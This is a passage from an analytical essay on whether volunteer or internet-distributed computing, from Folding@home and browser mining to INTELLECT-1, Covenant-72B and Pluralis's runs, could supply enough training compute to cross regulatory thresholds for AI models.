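Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months after it turned to the coronavirus in early 2020. Zimmerman and colleagues attribute this growth to people wanting to do something when they felt helpless. The volunteers' computers simulated a tenth of a second of the viral proteins' motion, and the simulations revealed more than 50 hidden pockets that drugs might target.

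Folding@home had trouble handling the volume of results. In April its director, Greg Bowman, wrote that about 6 terabytes were arriving every hour and that staff had shifted some of their effort from setting up projects to moving data off the servers, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* (2020). Spread across a million devices, that is only about 6 megabytes an hour each. In Epoch AI's example of a model the size of DeepSeek v3, a single machine would have to exchange nearly as much data for one uncompressed update as the whole Folding@home project received in an hour.

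On 13 April 2020 Folding@home announced a speed of about 2.4 exaFLOP/s, more than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined (Windows Central, *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer*, 2020). Epoch AI gives the peak as 2.43 exaFLOP/s, while Zimmerman and colleagues, who include the project's leaders, put it at 1.01 exaFLOP/s.

The gap seems to come mainly from how long a device counted as active. AnandTech (2020) noted in March that the public total included every device that had returned work in the past 50 days. Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that took part within a three-day window. In a thread on the project's forum, *Statistics (not the usual...)*, a volunteer pointed out that some machines in the public total had dropped out and others might be double-counted. When that total later passed 2.6 exaFLOP/s, volunteers in another thread,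 *Over 2 exaflops!*, doubted it because the amount of completed work wasn't rising.

The best-known device counts, 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million processor cores, belong to the lower figure. Kryś and colleagues give the second number as 4.8 million CPUs, but the original number is for cores. In AnandTech's table for March, 474,277 Windows processors had 3.59 million cores, or between seven and eight each. At that ratio, 4.8 million cores would have been roughly 600,000 processors.

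Both peak figures also depend on how operations are counted. Folding@home's FAQ page *FLOPS* distinguishes "native" operations from "x86" ones, named after the type of processor in most PCs. A graphics card can calculate an exponential in one native operation, but the project counts it as 20 x86 operations because an ordinary processor would need about that many. Additions and multiplications count as one either way. For protein simulation, the x86 total is about twice the native one.

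Zimmerman and colleagues report x86 operations. The 2.43 exaFLOP/s figure probably counts x86 operations too, because AnandTech's March figure of 1.5 exaFLOP/s did. Training a language model consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so the native count is a fairer measure for AI.

### What ordinary processors contributed

Kryś and colleagues calculate that graphics processors supplied about 94% of Folding@home's speed. The figure follows from the speeds that Zimmerman and colleagues assumed for each device:

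280,000 graphics processors × 3.53 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

4.8 million cores × 1.27 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Counting native operations lowers a graphics processor's assumed speed to 1.67 × 10¹² FLOP/s and the graphics processors' share of the work to about 88%. By either count, some 600,000 ordinary processors did only a small part of the work. Without the graphics processors, the pool would have needed more than five years to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

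This matters for the cryptojacking argument because browser miners ran on ordinary processors. Rüth and colleagues' estimate for Coinhive was equivalent to 58,000 to 292,000 browsers mining around the clock. If each had eight cores as fast as Folding@home assumes, their combined speed would have been 5.9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At their rated speed, 6 to 30 H100s can match that. About 8,400 of Folding@home's graphics cards could have matched even the higher figure.

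At those speeds, Coinhive's browsers would have taken between 11 and 54 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Folding@home deliberately assumes a low speed per core, and Zimmerman and colleagues note that a good desktop processor from 2013 is 3.6 times as fast per core. If every visitor had owned such a processor and a web page could have used all of it, the time would have fallen to between 3 and 15 years.

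### How much training the peak pool could have supplied

Epoch AI uses the 2.43 exaFLOP/s figure to estimate the largest training run that a pool like Folding@home could support. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so over 100 days:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is twice the EU threshold and similar to the training compute of GPT-4 and Llama 3, which were frontier models in 2023 and 2024. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the California and New York laws would take 476 days.

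But no training run uses its hardware's full speed. Epoch AI assumes 30% for a large datacentre. At that rate, the same pool would supply 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, no longer enough to cross the EU threshold. The table repeats the calculation for Zimmerman and colleagues' three-day count, in x86 and then native operations.

| Speed of the pool | Share used | FLOP in 100 days | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
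|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (public total) | 100% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 476 days |
| 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (public total) | 30% | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 159 days | 4.3 years |
| 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (three-day count) | 100% | 8.7 × 10²⁴ | 115 days | 3.1 years |
| 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (three-day count) | 30% | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 382 days | 10.5 years |
| 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (three-day count, native) | 100% | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 218 days | 6 years |
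| 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (three-day count, native) | 30% | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2 years | 20 years |

Even the rows at 30% are probably too optimistic for the 2020 pool. They were calculated with the pool at its peak for the whole run, but volunteers come and go. Anderson cites studies in which volunteers' desktops were available about 60% of the time, and reports that jobs lasting weeks or months often don't finish because people leave or lose patience.

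Strangers' computers also return wrong answers, sometimes because their owners deliberately falsify them. Projects that use Anderson's software can guard against this by giving the same job to two computers and comparing the results, which at least halves the useful capacity. A newer method avoids most of that loss by checking reliable computers only occasionally.

Memory is another limit. The devices in Anderson's pool averaged 11.4 gigabytes, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and training has to store more than the parameters. The machines would have to split the model and pass intermediate results to each other. Anderson considers volunteer computing a poor fit for work that needs very large memory or a lot of communication, and the computers in Folding@home never had to synchronise with each other.

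A pool with the same number of cards today could have a much higher ceiling than this estimate, though it would still face all the other problems. Folding@home mostly computes with 32-bit numbers, while AI developers usually train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which recent graphics cards process much faster. The native speed assumed for each Folding@home card is also only a third of the 5 trillion FLOP/s that Zimmerman and colleagues give for the GTX 980, a gaming card from 2014.

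A project would need about 7.7 million cards as fast as a GTX 980 to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization, or 28 times as many as Folding@home had at its peak. With newer cards, it might need only one or two million. That many gaming cards exist, but no volunteer project has come close to gathering them.

### How much computing power consumers own

Anderson's figure of 6,000 exaFLOP/s for the world's desktops and laptops is a theoretical peak. He estimates how much of it volunteers might realistically lend. Between 5% and 10% of people who hear about volunteer computing take part, and desktops are available 60% of the time, which leaves 180 to 360 exaFLOP/s. He rounds this to "hundreds of ExaFLOPS" and expects phones to add a similar amount.

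Anderson's estimate assumes that every computer owner hears about volunteer computing, which is far from true. Even in April 2020, when the pandemic brought Folding@home volunteers and worldwide publicity, the project reached only about 1% of the estimated potential.

A figure for graphics cards alone would be more useful, since they did most of the computing. Kryś and colleagues called for a precise figure in 2025, but none seems to be readily available. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its count of Nvidia's AI chips, although it notes that some AI practitioners use them. Export records would not provide this figure either. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes consumer graphics cards as largely exempt from US export controls in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, even though some suit heavy computing.

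Lent computers used to be much cheaper than rented ones. Anderson calculated that a typical project spent about $100,000 a year to get a petaFLOP/s from volunteers, while renting the same speed from Amazon would have cost $42 million. But he priced ordinary cloud processors. A single H100 now has a peak of about a petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, so the volunteers' cost advantage has mostly disappeared for AI work.

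### After the peak

Most of the pandemic volunteers left. By 31 October 2025, Folding@home's public total had fallen to 24.8 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the April 2020 figure. Counted in native operations, the total was 12.9 petaFLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 13 H100s. At that rate, the pool would need almost 25 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

One team of hardware enthusiasts shows the same decline. *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026), a thread on the team's forum, reports that the team had 1,481 active members during the pandemic, 83 during a recruiting drive in January 2024, and between 42 and 49 a day in the first days of January 2026. One team can't represent the whole project, and its members were keen enough to organise a record attempt.

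The project is still running. Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) reports new work on cancer and Ebola, and disruption from cuts to US government grants. It also describes how a team at Microsoft used Folding@home's data to train a generative model that imitates protein simulations with a fraction of the computation. The volunteers' computers thus helped produce an AI model by supplying training data. The European Commission's guidelines probably wouldn't count the volunteers' computation towards that model's total, since they cover the computation behind private training data and Folding@home shares its data openly.

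Folding@home recruited openly through the press and social media, and the chipmaker NVIDIA (2020) encouraged owners of its graphics cards to join. Folding@home's *How can I get a copy of all of the current stats?* explains that anyone can download daily totals for every user and team. A hidden pool's operator would have to recruit without this publicity, so Folding@home's million devices are poor evidence that someone could secretly gather as many.

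The pool was hard to measure despite its openness. Zimmerman and colleagues attribute this to the variety of hardware, volunteers' freedom to switch off, and measures that protect their anonymity. The published estimates of the peak differ by a factor of 2.4, or nearly five if the lower one is converted to native operations. By comparison, the European Commission accepts an error of 30% in a provider's estimate of training compute. A volunteer project that trained a model could avoid the problem by using the Commission's formula based on parameters and training tokens.

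## Training over the internet: INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

Folding@home's volunteers could switch off their computers at any time because no work unit depended on another volunteer's. A mining guess is even more self-contained. It needs little memory and produces only a few bytes to send back. The pool can check it by computing one hash, so a visitor would have gained nothing by cheating.

Training is harder on every one of these counts. A machine has to hold the model and the running figures that the training method keeps for each parameter, usually about 16 bytes per parameter in all. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 160 gigabytes, five times the memory of the largest gaming cards. The machine sends back a change to every parameter, which amounts to gigabytes of data. Nobody can tell by looking at 10 billion small changes whether they came from honest work. The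 most direct test is to apply them to the model and see whether it predicts text better, which takes additional computation.

Researchers have made the most progress on communication, and that progress is the main reason why people now take training over the internet seriously.

### Working apart for longer

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that machines training one model can synchronise far less often than after every step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, starts every worker with the same parameters and its own portion of the data. A worker here can be a whole group of connected chips. Each one trains alone for H steps, often several hundred, and then works out how far its parameters have moved. The workers average these movements:

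Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

Here k is the number of workers, θ the shared parameters at the start of the round and θᵢ the parameters that worker i ended with. If a parameter started at 1.00 and two workers moved it to 0.90 and 0.94, the average movement is 0.08, and the shared value goes to roughly 0.92. In practice a second optimiser makes this update and carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving the same way moves a little further each time. Every worker then starts the next round from the new shared parameters.

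The main experiment used a tiny model, with 150 million parameters. Eight workers synchronised every 500 steps, which cut communication 500-fold. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same amount of computation (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better).

Later methods also shrink what the workers send. They can round each number to 8, 4 or even 2 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes and add the rest to the next round. They can also send the model in pieces while training continues, so that the chips are rarely idle. These reductions multiply with those from synchronising less often, so a worker that synchronises every 100 steps and sends 8-bit numbers transmits 400 times less data than one that sends 32-bit numbers after every step.

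None of this reduces the amount of computation that training needs, or the memory. It only makes slow connections more tolerable.

### What infrequent synchronisation costs

Douillard and colleagues found that synchronising less often makes the model only slightly worse. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut communication to a twentieth and raised perplexity by 2.9%.

The number of workers matters more for training on home computers, because a home pool would have so many. In the same study, going from 8 workers to 64 used eight times as much computation and data but only improved perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96, which was slightly worse than the result with 16 workers.

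Epoch AI takes a more general estimate from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. Going from one worker to eight has the same effect on the model as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the same penalty applied to each further eightfold increase, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much compute as a single datacentre to train an equally good model. A million workers, about as many devices as Folding@home had at its peak, would need about 15 times as much. Nobody has trained a model with close to that many workers, so these are rough guesses at the penalty.

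There is also some evidence that DiLoCo does less visible damage. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 550 million parameters, once with DiLoCo and once with ordinary training, and then taught each version to hold a conversation. The DiLoCo version was somewhat worse before this second stage and much worse after it. It answered 25% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing, while the ordinary version answered 33% correctly. Switching to ordinary training for the second stage didn't repair the damage.

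Acker and colleagues suggest that the workers' internal representations drift apart in ways that averaging can't undo. They may be right, but they tested one small model with one set of training choices, and its prediction error was already noticeably higher after the first stage. Poor tuning might explain much of the result. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, found no comparable damage in models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained by eight groups of chips, and reports that later training stages worked normally. The damage seems avoidable with large models and a few well-equipped workers, which is encouraging for datacentres but is little evidence about training on thousands of weak machines.

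### INTELLECT-1

The start-up Prime Intellect organised the first large public test. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. By the usual formula, this took 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Thirty contributors supplied the machines, including companies such as Hugging Face and individuals using pseudonyms. Every machine was a server with eight H100s, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars. At most 14 servers ran at once, in up to eight datacentres on three continents. The run was decentralised in that many parties owned the hardware, but none of it ran on consumer devices.

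Each server trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then synchronised. When all the servers were in the United States, the median synchronisation took 103 seconds. When servers in Europe and Asia were included, it took 469 seconds, and the servers spent 83% of their time training.

These figures came from connections of between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits a second. The servers passed their changes around in a ring, which with 14 servers means each has to send nearly twice the size of the compressed model, or about 19 gigabytes. Sending that much at the 60 megabits a second that Epoch AI uses for home uploads would take 41 minutes, longer than the training between synchronisations. A slower home machine would also take longer to complete its 100 steps, so the proportion of time lost might be smaller, but only because the training itself would be much slower.

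Contributors could join and leave during training, within limits. Everyone else paused for the 30 to 60 minutes a newcomer needed to receive the current model, which was acceptable because newcomers arrived only every few days. When four of the 12 active servers dropped out together, the team went back to a saved copy of the model. A visitor who stayed for 24 seconds, as on the parked domains, would have received little more than 1% of the model even on a datacentre connection.

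INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as expected for its size and data. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, between Meta's LLaMA-7B (35.1%) and LLaMA-13B (46.9%), which had trained on the same number of tokens. Epoch AI compares it to another model of the time that used similar compute, and considers the loss from decentralisation modest. Jaghouar and colleagues go further and say their results show that training frontier models this way is feasible, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a 10-billion-parameter model. One site with 112 H100s, running at the speed the team measured without any communication, could have trained the model in about two weeks.

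### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run eight times as large as INTELLECT-1. The company Covenant AI coordinated the training of a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP and about a twentieth of its upper one.

Prime Intellect chose who could contribute to INTELLECT-1, but anyone could join Covenant-72B and earn cryptocurrency, as in the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter run by some of the same researchers. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. This figure counts blockchain identifiers, which can change hands, so the true number may be higher. A regulator trying to find out who supplied the computing would have had a list of these identifiers but few names.

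Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. The model needs nearly 1.2 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, which eight B200s can just about provide. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a participant with eight had about 18 H100-equivalents, more than the registration limit of 16 in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Under that treaty, every participant with the standard equipment would have had to register separately, whether or not the pool as a whole counted as a cluster.

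On average, 16.9 participants contributed to each round. They trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds synchronising. From the amount of text they processed in that time, their combined useful speed works out at about 69 petaFLOP/s. Anderson's 700,000 volunteer devices averaged 93 petaFLOP/s on work that suited them far better. About 135 accelerators thus came close to matching them, while doing something that most of those devices could not have done at all. (Epoch AI credits the Covenant network with 900 petaFLOP/s, but this looks more like the theoretical 8-bit peak of all the connected chips.)

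Synchronisation was short because the participants sent little data. They divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. A block then took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. They saved what they hadn't sent and added it to later rounds. Since they also synchronised only every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of more than 4,000.

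The download limit that Lidin and colleagues report seems inconsistent with their reported time. Even after compression, each contribution is about 2 gigabytes, and every participant had to download up to 19 others. At the stated limit of 500 megabits a second, this would take about ten minutes, but they report 70 seconds. They may have meant 500 megabytes a second, at which it would take 76 seconds. The difference matters here because a good home connection can reach 500 megabits a second, but few homes have 500 megabytes a second.

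Downloading every participant's contribution also becomes impractical as a pool grows. With 10,000 participants, each would have to download about 20 terabytes every round. Averaging the contributions as they pass between participants, as INTELLECT-1's ring did, avoids this problem but makes the whole pool wait for its slowest connection.

### Checking strangers' work

Because anyone could join, a program called a validator checked participants' results. It measured how well the model predicted small samples of text before and after applying a participant's changes. This took too much computation to do for everyone, so the validator tested only some participants each round and kept a running ranking of them all. Checks that needed less computation, such as whether a participant was working from the current version of the model, applied to everyone.

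The validator also had to catch people who copied someone else's contribution. It assigned each participant specific training data, then compared how much their changes improved the model on that data and on other data. A participant whose changes helped more on the other data had probably not done the assigned work, so the validator gave them a negative score. The system also scaled down unusually large changes so that no single participant could dominate the average.

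An average of 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and nearly a third of the submissions went unused. Some failed the checks, and others were surplus, because the system accepted at most 20 and kept a few spare participants in case others left. A mining pool avoids this waste because it can credit every valid guess, however slow the machine that made it.

Participation still fell short of expectations at one stage, and the team had to extend the training schedule to reach its target. Contributions passed through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large internet company, so the run also depended on an ordinary commercial service.

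The finished model is good by the standards of 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B, at 80.6% against 84.3%. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because Covenant-72B had newer and probably better data, which could hide a loss from the training method. But the result does show that training over the internet can produce a useful model. The first checkpoint of an earlier decentralised run, Psyche Consilience, had done no better than guessing on MMLU, despite having 40 billion parameters and training on 1.2 trillion tokens.

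### Reinforcement learning is closer to mining

Some training does divide into independent pieces. In reinforcement learning, an existing model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The attempts don't depend on one another, and they can come from a version of the model that is a few updates old. Scoring can be quick for mathematics problems.

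*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this method on a 32-billion-parameter model, again with contributors from around the world who could join without permission. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those adjusting the parameters.

This is the part of AI development that an operator could most easily move onto scattered machines. But each contributor's machine has to hold the model, which takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and keep downloading new versions of it. Someone still has to make the updates on better hardware. *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes how Pluralis, another start-up, used Macs to generate the attempts and a datacentre chip to make the updates.

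The method also needs a capable model to start from. INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, which a Chinese company had already trained and released. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, so it is unclear whether the extra training helped much. They don't know whether the cause was decentralisation or problems common to reinforcement learning at the time. Prime Intellect trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

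### Several sites with one owner

The big companies also use low-communication methods, because a single site may not have enough electricity for the next model, and because the more chips a company connects, the more often one breaks and holds up the rest. These runs are distributed training too, but a regulator knows whom to ask about them because a big company operates each one.

| Run | Kind of training | Organiser | Hardware | Parameters |
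|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralised | Prime Intellect, with 30 contributors | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | 10 billion |
| Covenant-72B | Decentralised | Covenant AI, with at least 70 participants | About 17 participants at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | 72.7 billion |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Distributed | NVIDIA | Two datacentres | 340 billion |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Distributed | Google | Google's own chips in four US regions | 12 billion |

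NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 first in one datacentre with 3,072 chips and then across two about 1,000 kilometres apart. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google more recently trained a 12-billion-parameter model over much slower links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. In Google's tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

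The original DiLoCo still made every worker wait for the slowest. In the new version, each group of chips trains continuously and exchanges pieces of the model with a central program, which can update the model using whichever groups have reported. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and it waits briefly for slower groups if there is time to spare. In a test with two generations of chips, updating without the short wait cut the average score on image tasks from 37.6% to 25.7%, and adding the wait brought it back to 37.0%.

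Google tested this tolerance of slow and unreliable machines on much smaller differences in speed than a pool of home computers would have. The slowest groups in that experiment were 18% behind the fastest, plus a further 10% variation that the researchers added. By comparison, Coinhive's miner was nearly ten times as fast on a good desktop as on a cheap phone.

The difference in failure rates is far greater. Google simulated up to 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. A browser tab that closes after 24 seconds fails more than a million times as often. With 1.2 million chips, a chip failed every 26 seconds. Eight independent groups of chips still did 88% of the work they would have done without failures, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop broken chips. When a group returned after a failure, it could copy the current model from another group over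 Google's own network.

Google can also add spare capacity during a run. In one experiment, it quadrupled the number of groups for half of the computation, and training took 62% of the usual time. The lowest figure possible in that test was 50%. The method will probably matter most to companies with idle accelerators in several cities, which can now put them to use.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts, enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. One company would run all the sites, so this would be distributed rather than decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any useful technique from the decentralised projects, so better algorithms alone won't close the gap between those projects and the companies.

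### Whether the internet pools will catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier training had recently grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in 2031.

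Epoch AI doesn't expect the faster trend to last that long, because of limits on hardware rather than bandwidth. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available techniques for reducing traffic. Epoch AI estimates that more compression could allow about 64 times as much training compute over the same connections, and that overlapping communication with training could allow a further fourfold increase. If these gains multiply, they would take a run like INTELLECT-1 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but nobody has shown that they do.

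Finding enough chips is harder. Epoch AI looked at two precedents for how many machines a project could gather without a large company behind it. The smaller is Folding@home at its peak. The larger is Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would pay for an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If these precedents mark the ends of the range, decentralised runs might grow 50 to 5,000 times larger than they were then.

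Epoch AI's estimate that this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate seems too generous. At 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Meanwhile, frontier training compute, growing 5-fold a year from Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would pass 3 × 10²⁷ in about 14 months. On these numbers, decentralised training does not catch up unless frontier training slows down, so Epoch AI's judgement that it won't catch up this decade seems, if anything, cautious.

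The main argument against the forecast is that projects could pay people to contribute computing power. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years because it paid people to take part, and they think AI training could do the same. In principle there are enough chips, since the largest datacentre holds less than 2% of the world's AI accelerators and many of the others must be idle some of the time. Covenant-72B shows that payment can attract owners of powerful hardware who have no other connection to the project.

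The argument about decentralised training is reasonable, but Bitcoin's history counts against expecting home computers to do the work. Bitcoin mining began on personal computers, which specialised machines then displaced. The same would probably happen in an AI network that pays for useful work, and Covenant-72B has in effect used specialised machines from the start.

The record since Epoch AI's forecast is short. Covenant-72B appeared 16 months after INTELLECT-1 finished and was eight times as large. That is nearly 5-fold growth a year, about the same as the frontier. It was still about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4, by then an old model. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and Epoch AI's 20-fold figure draws on many more, but these two give no sign that the gap is closing.

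For compute accounting, legal thresholds may be a better comparison than the frontier, because they stay fixed while the pools grow. A decentralised run would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with about 21 times the compute of Covenant-72B. If the largest decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year from March 2026, one would reach the threshold in spring 2027. At 5-fold a year, one would reach it in early 2028. At the efficiency Covenant-72B achieved, such a run would need the equivalent of several thousand B200s for a few months, and participants would have bought or rented that hardware from suppliers who keep records.

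## Training on home computers, from the 2021 collaborations to CrowdGPT

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were trained on datacentre servers, even when individuals paid for them. A few other projects have asked people to train models on their own computers. These projects are the closest thing to a direct test of the argument from cryptojacking, although the owners all knew what their machines were doing. It is often hard to tell how much of the training happened in people's homes.

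### A Bengali model trained by volunteers

In *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) set out to let small groups jointly train models that they could not afford to train alone. They trained a model for Bengali, which has more than 230 million native speakers but had few language models. Thirty Bengali speakers and ten other volunteers contributed 91 devices over eight days. Usually 15 to 35 devices were active at once, depending on the time of day. The median contribution was about a day and a half of processing, though some people ran several devices and gave more than 200 hours.

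The model, sahajBERT, had only 17 million parameters and learned to fill in missing words rather than write text. It reuses the same parameters across layers, so a machine does a lot of arithmetic for every number it has to send, which made slow connections less of a problem. The average device used about 7 gigabytes of traffic an hour, similar to high-quality video streaming.

The volunteers' graphics chips ranged from an old gaming card, the GTX 1060, to the V100, a datacentre accelerator. Each device worked through examples at its own pace, and the devices combined their results only after they had together processed a large batch. A slow machine therefore contributed less but did not hold up the others. The software assigned more of the combining to machines with good connections and adjusted the shares as people joined and left. It could also combine results in small groups, so that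 a lost connection spoiled only one group's result. This mattered because, in trials with several hundred volunteers, at least one person had network trouble in most rounds.

Diskin and colleagues also tested how slow connections affect training, using 16 identical cloud chips. Limiting the chips' connections to between 50 and 200 megabits a second made training about 2.5 times slower. Better load-sharing and 12 extra machines (four helpers and eight part-time trainers) brought training back to 74% of its original speed.

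The finished model, sahajBERT, scored 95.5 on recognising names in Bengali text, against 96.5 for XLM-R, a 560-million-parameter model trained on 500 datacentre chips. It did slightly better than XLM-R on sorting news articles, with 92.0% against 90.1%. XLM-R covers 100 languages, however, which is a harder task. Step for step, sahajBERT learned almost exactly as it did in ordinary training, and it finished 1.8 times as fast as a comparison run on eight V100s.

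Eight V100s fit in one server, so this was a small amount of computing, and home computers did only part of it. Volunteers received instructions for using free cloud services as well as their own machines, and the organisers added 16 rented cloud chips.

### Pluralis's public runs

Every device in the Bengali project could hold the whole model. A model with 7.5 billion parameters needs about 120 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, far more than any gaming card has. Pluralis, the start-up that used Macs for reinforcement learning, splits the model so that each machine holds a few layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the result on. Epoch AI points out that this lets cards with little memory help train a large model.

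The machines then have to communicate in the middle of every calculation, which slows training. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin calculates that for a passage of about 4,000 tokens, sending one layer's output over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about five seconds, and sending the output of all 32 layers takes about three minutes. Training needs hundreds of thousands of such passes. Pluralis redesigned the model so that machines could compress these outputs about a hundredfold without losing information.

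It tested this publicly in September 2025 with a run called Node0. The instructions in *node0* specified a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory, 80 gigabytes of disk space and an open network port. A good gaming PC meets these requirements, but most laptops don't. Over three weeks, 303 participants supplied more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards, many of them over connections slower than 100 megabits a second.

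The run processed 36 billion tokens, which works out at 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. According to Snewin, 78 participants contributed more than 10¹⁸ FLOP each. The other 225, who made up most of the participants, therefore supplied at most 14% of the total together, even though the run was built for ordinary hardware.

Node0's prediction error stayed close to that of a centralised comparison run, although machines dropped out constantly and some combined their results with only a tenth of their peers. Node0 used about five training tokens per parameter, compared with 100 for INTELLECT-1, so it was more a test of the system than an attempt at a useful model.

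Pluralis went much further in 2026, training Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). The run took 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1. That is about a third of the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP and 1/325 of the upper one, but three times the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

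In total, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at any one time. Counting returns, they joined 669 times and left 607 times. One mass departure briefly raised the prediction error. The pool processed text at 63% of the rate of an ordinary H100 cluster with the same rated speed.

### How much of this happened at home

Avraham and colleagues fairly describe the contributed hardware as predominantly consumer graphics cards, since 55% of the machines had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, both sold for gaming. But many of the machines were probably rented servers rather than home computers. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, several times what a gaming PC normally has, and the median download speed was 703 megabits a second.

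The mix of machines also shifted away from home hardware as the run went on. By late June the L40S, a datacentre card, made up 35% of the connected machines, and the combined share of the two gaming cards had fallen from about half to 40%. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* confirms that its runs combine home computers with machines from cloud companies and from marketplaces where small operators rent out graphics cards.

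The entry requirements encouraged this. Participants needed 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits a second, with a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Because of the delay limit, Pluralis' *Agora Client* advises people to use a machine in North America, where the other participants are. Willing owners in India or Brazil could not have helped, however many there were. *Agora Client* also lists five cloud companies whose machines can run the software.

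Pluralis supplied a good deal of the computing too. It trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps. After that, it ran all the machines for the first and last parts of the model, and those machines had 30% of the pool's combined rated speed. It also kept another 20 machines among the volunteers'.

Together, Pluralis's machines and everyone else's had a rated speed equal to about 40 H100s. At the rate they actually trained, they would have needed nearly 36 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching it in 100 days would take about 13,500 comparable machines. Gamers own many more cards than that, so a shortage of hardware doesn't rule out such a run.

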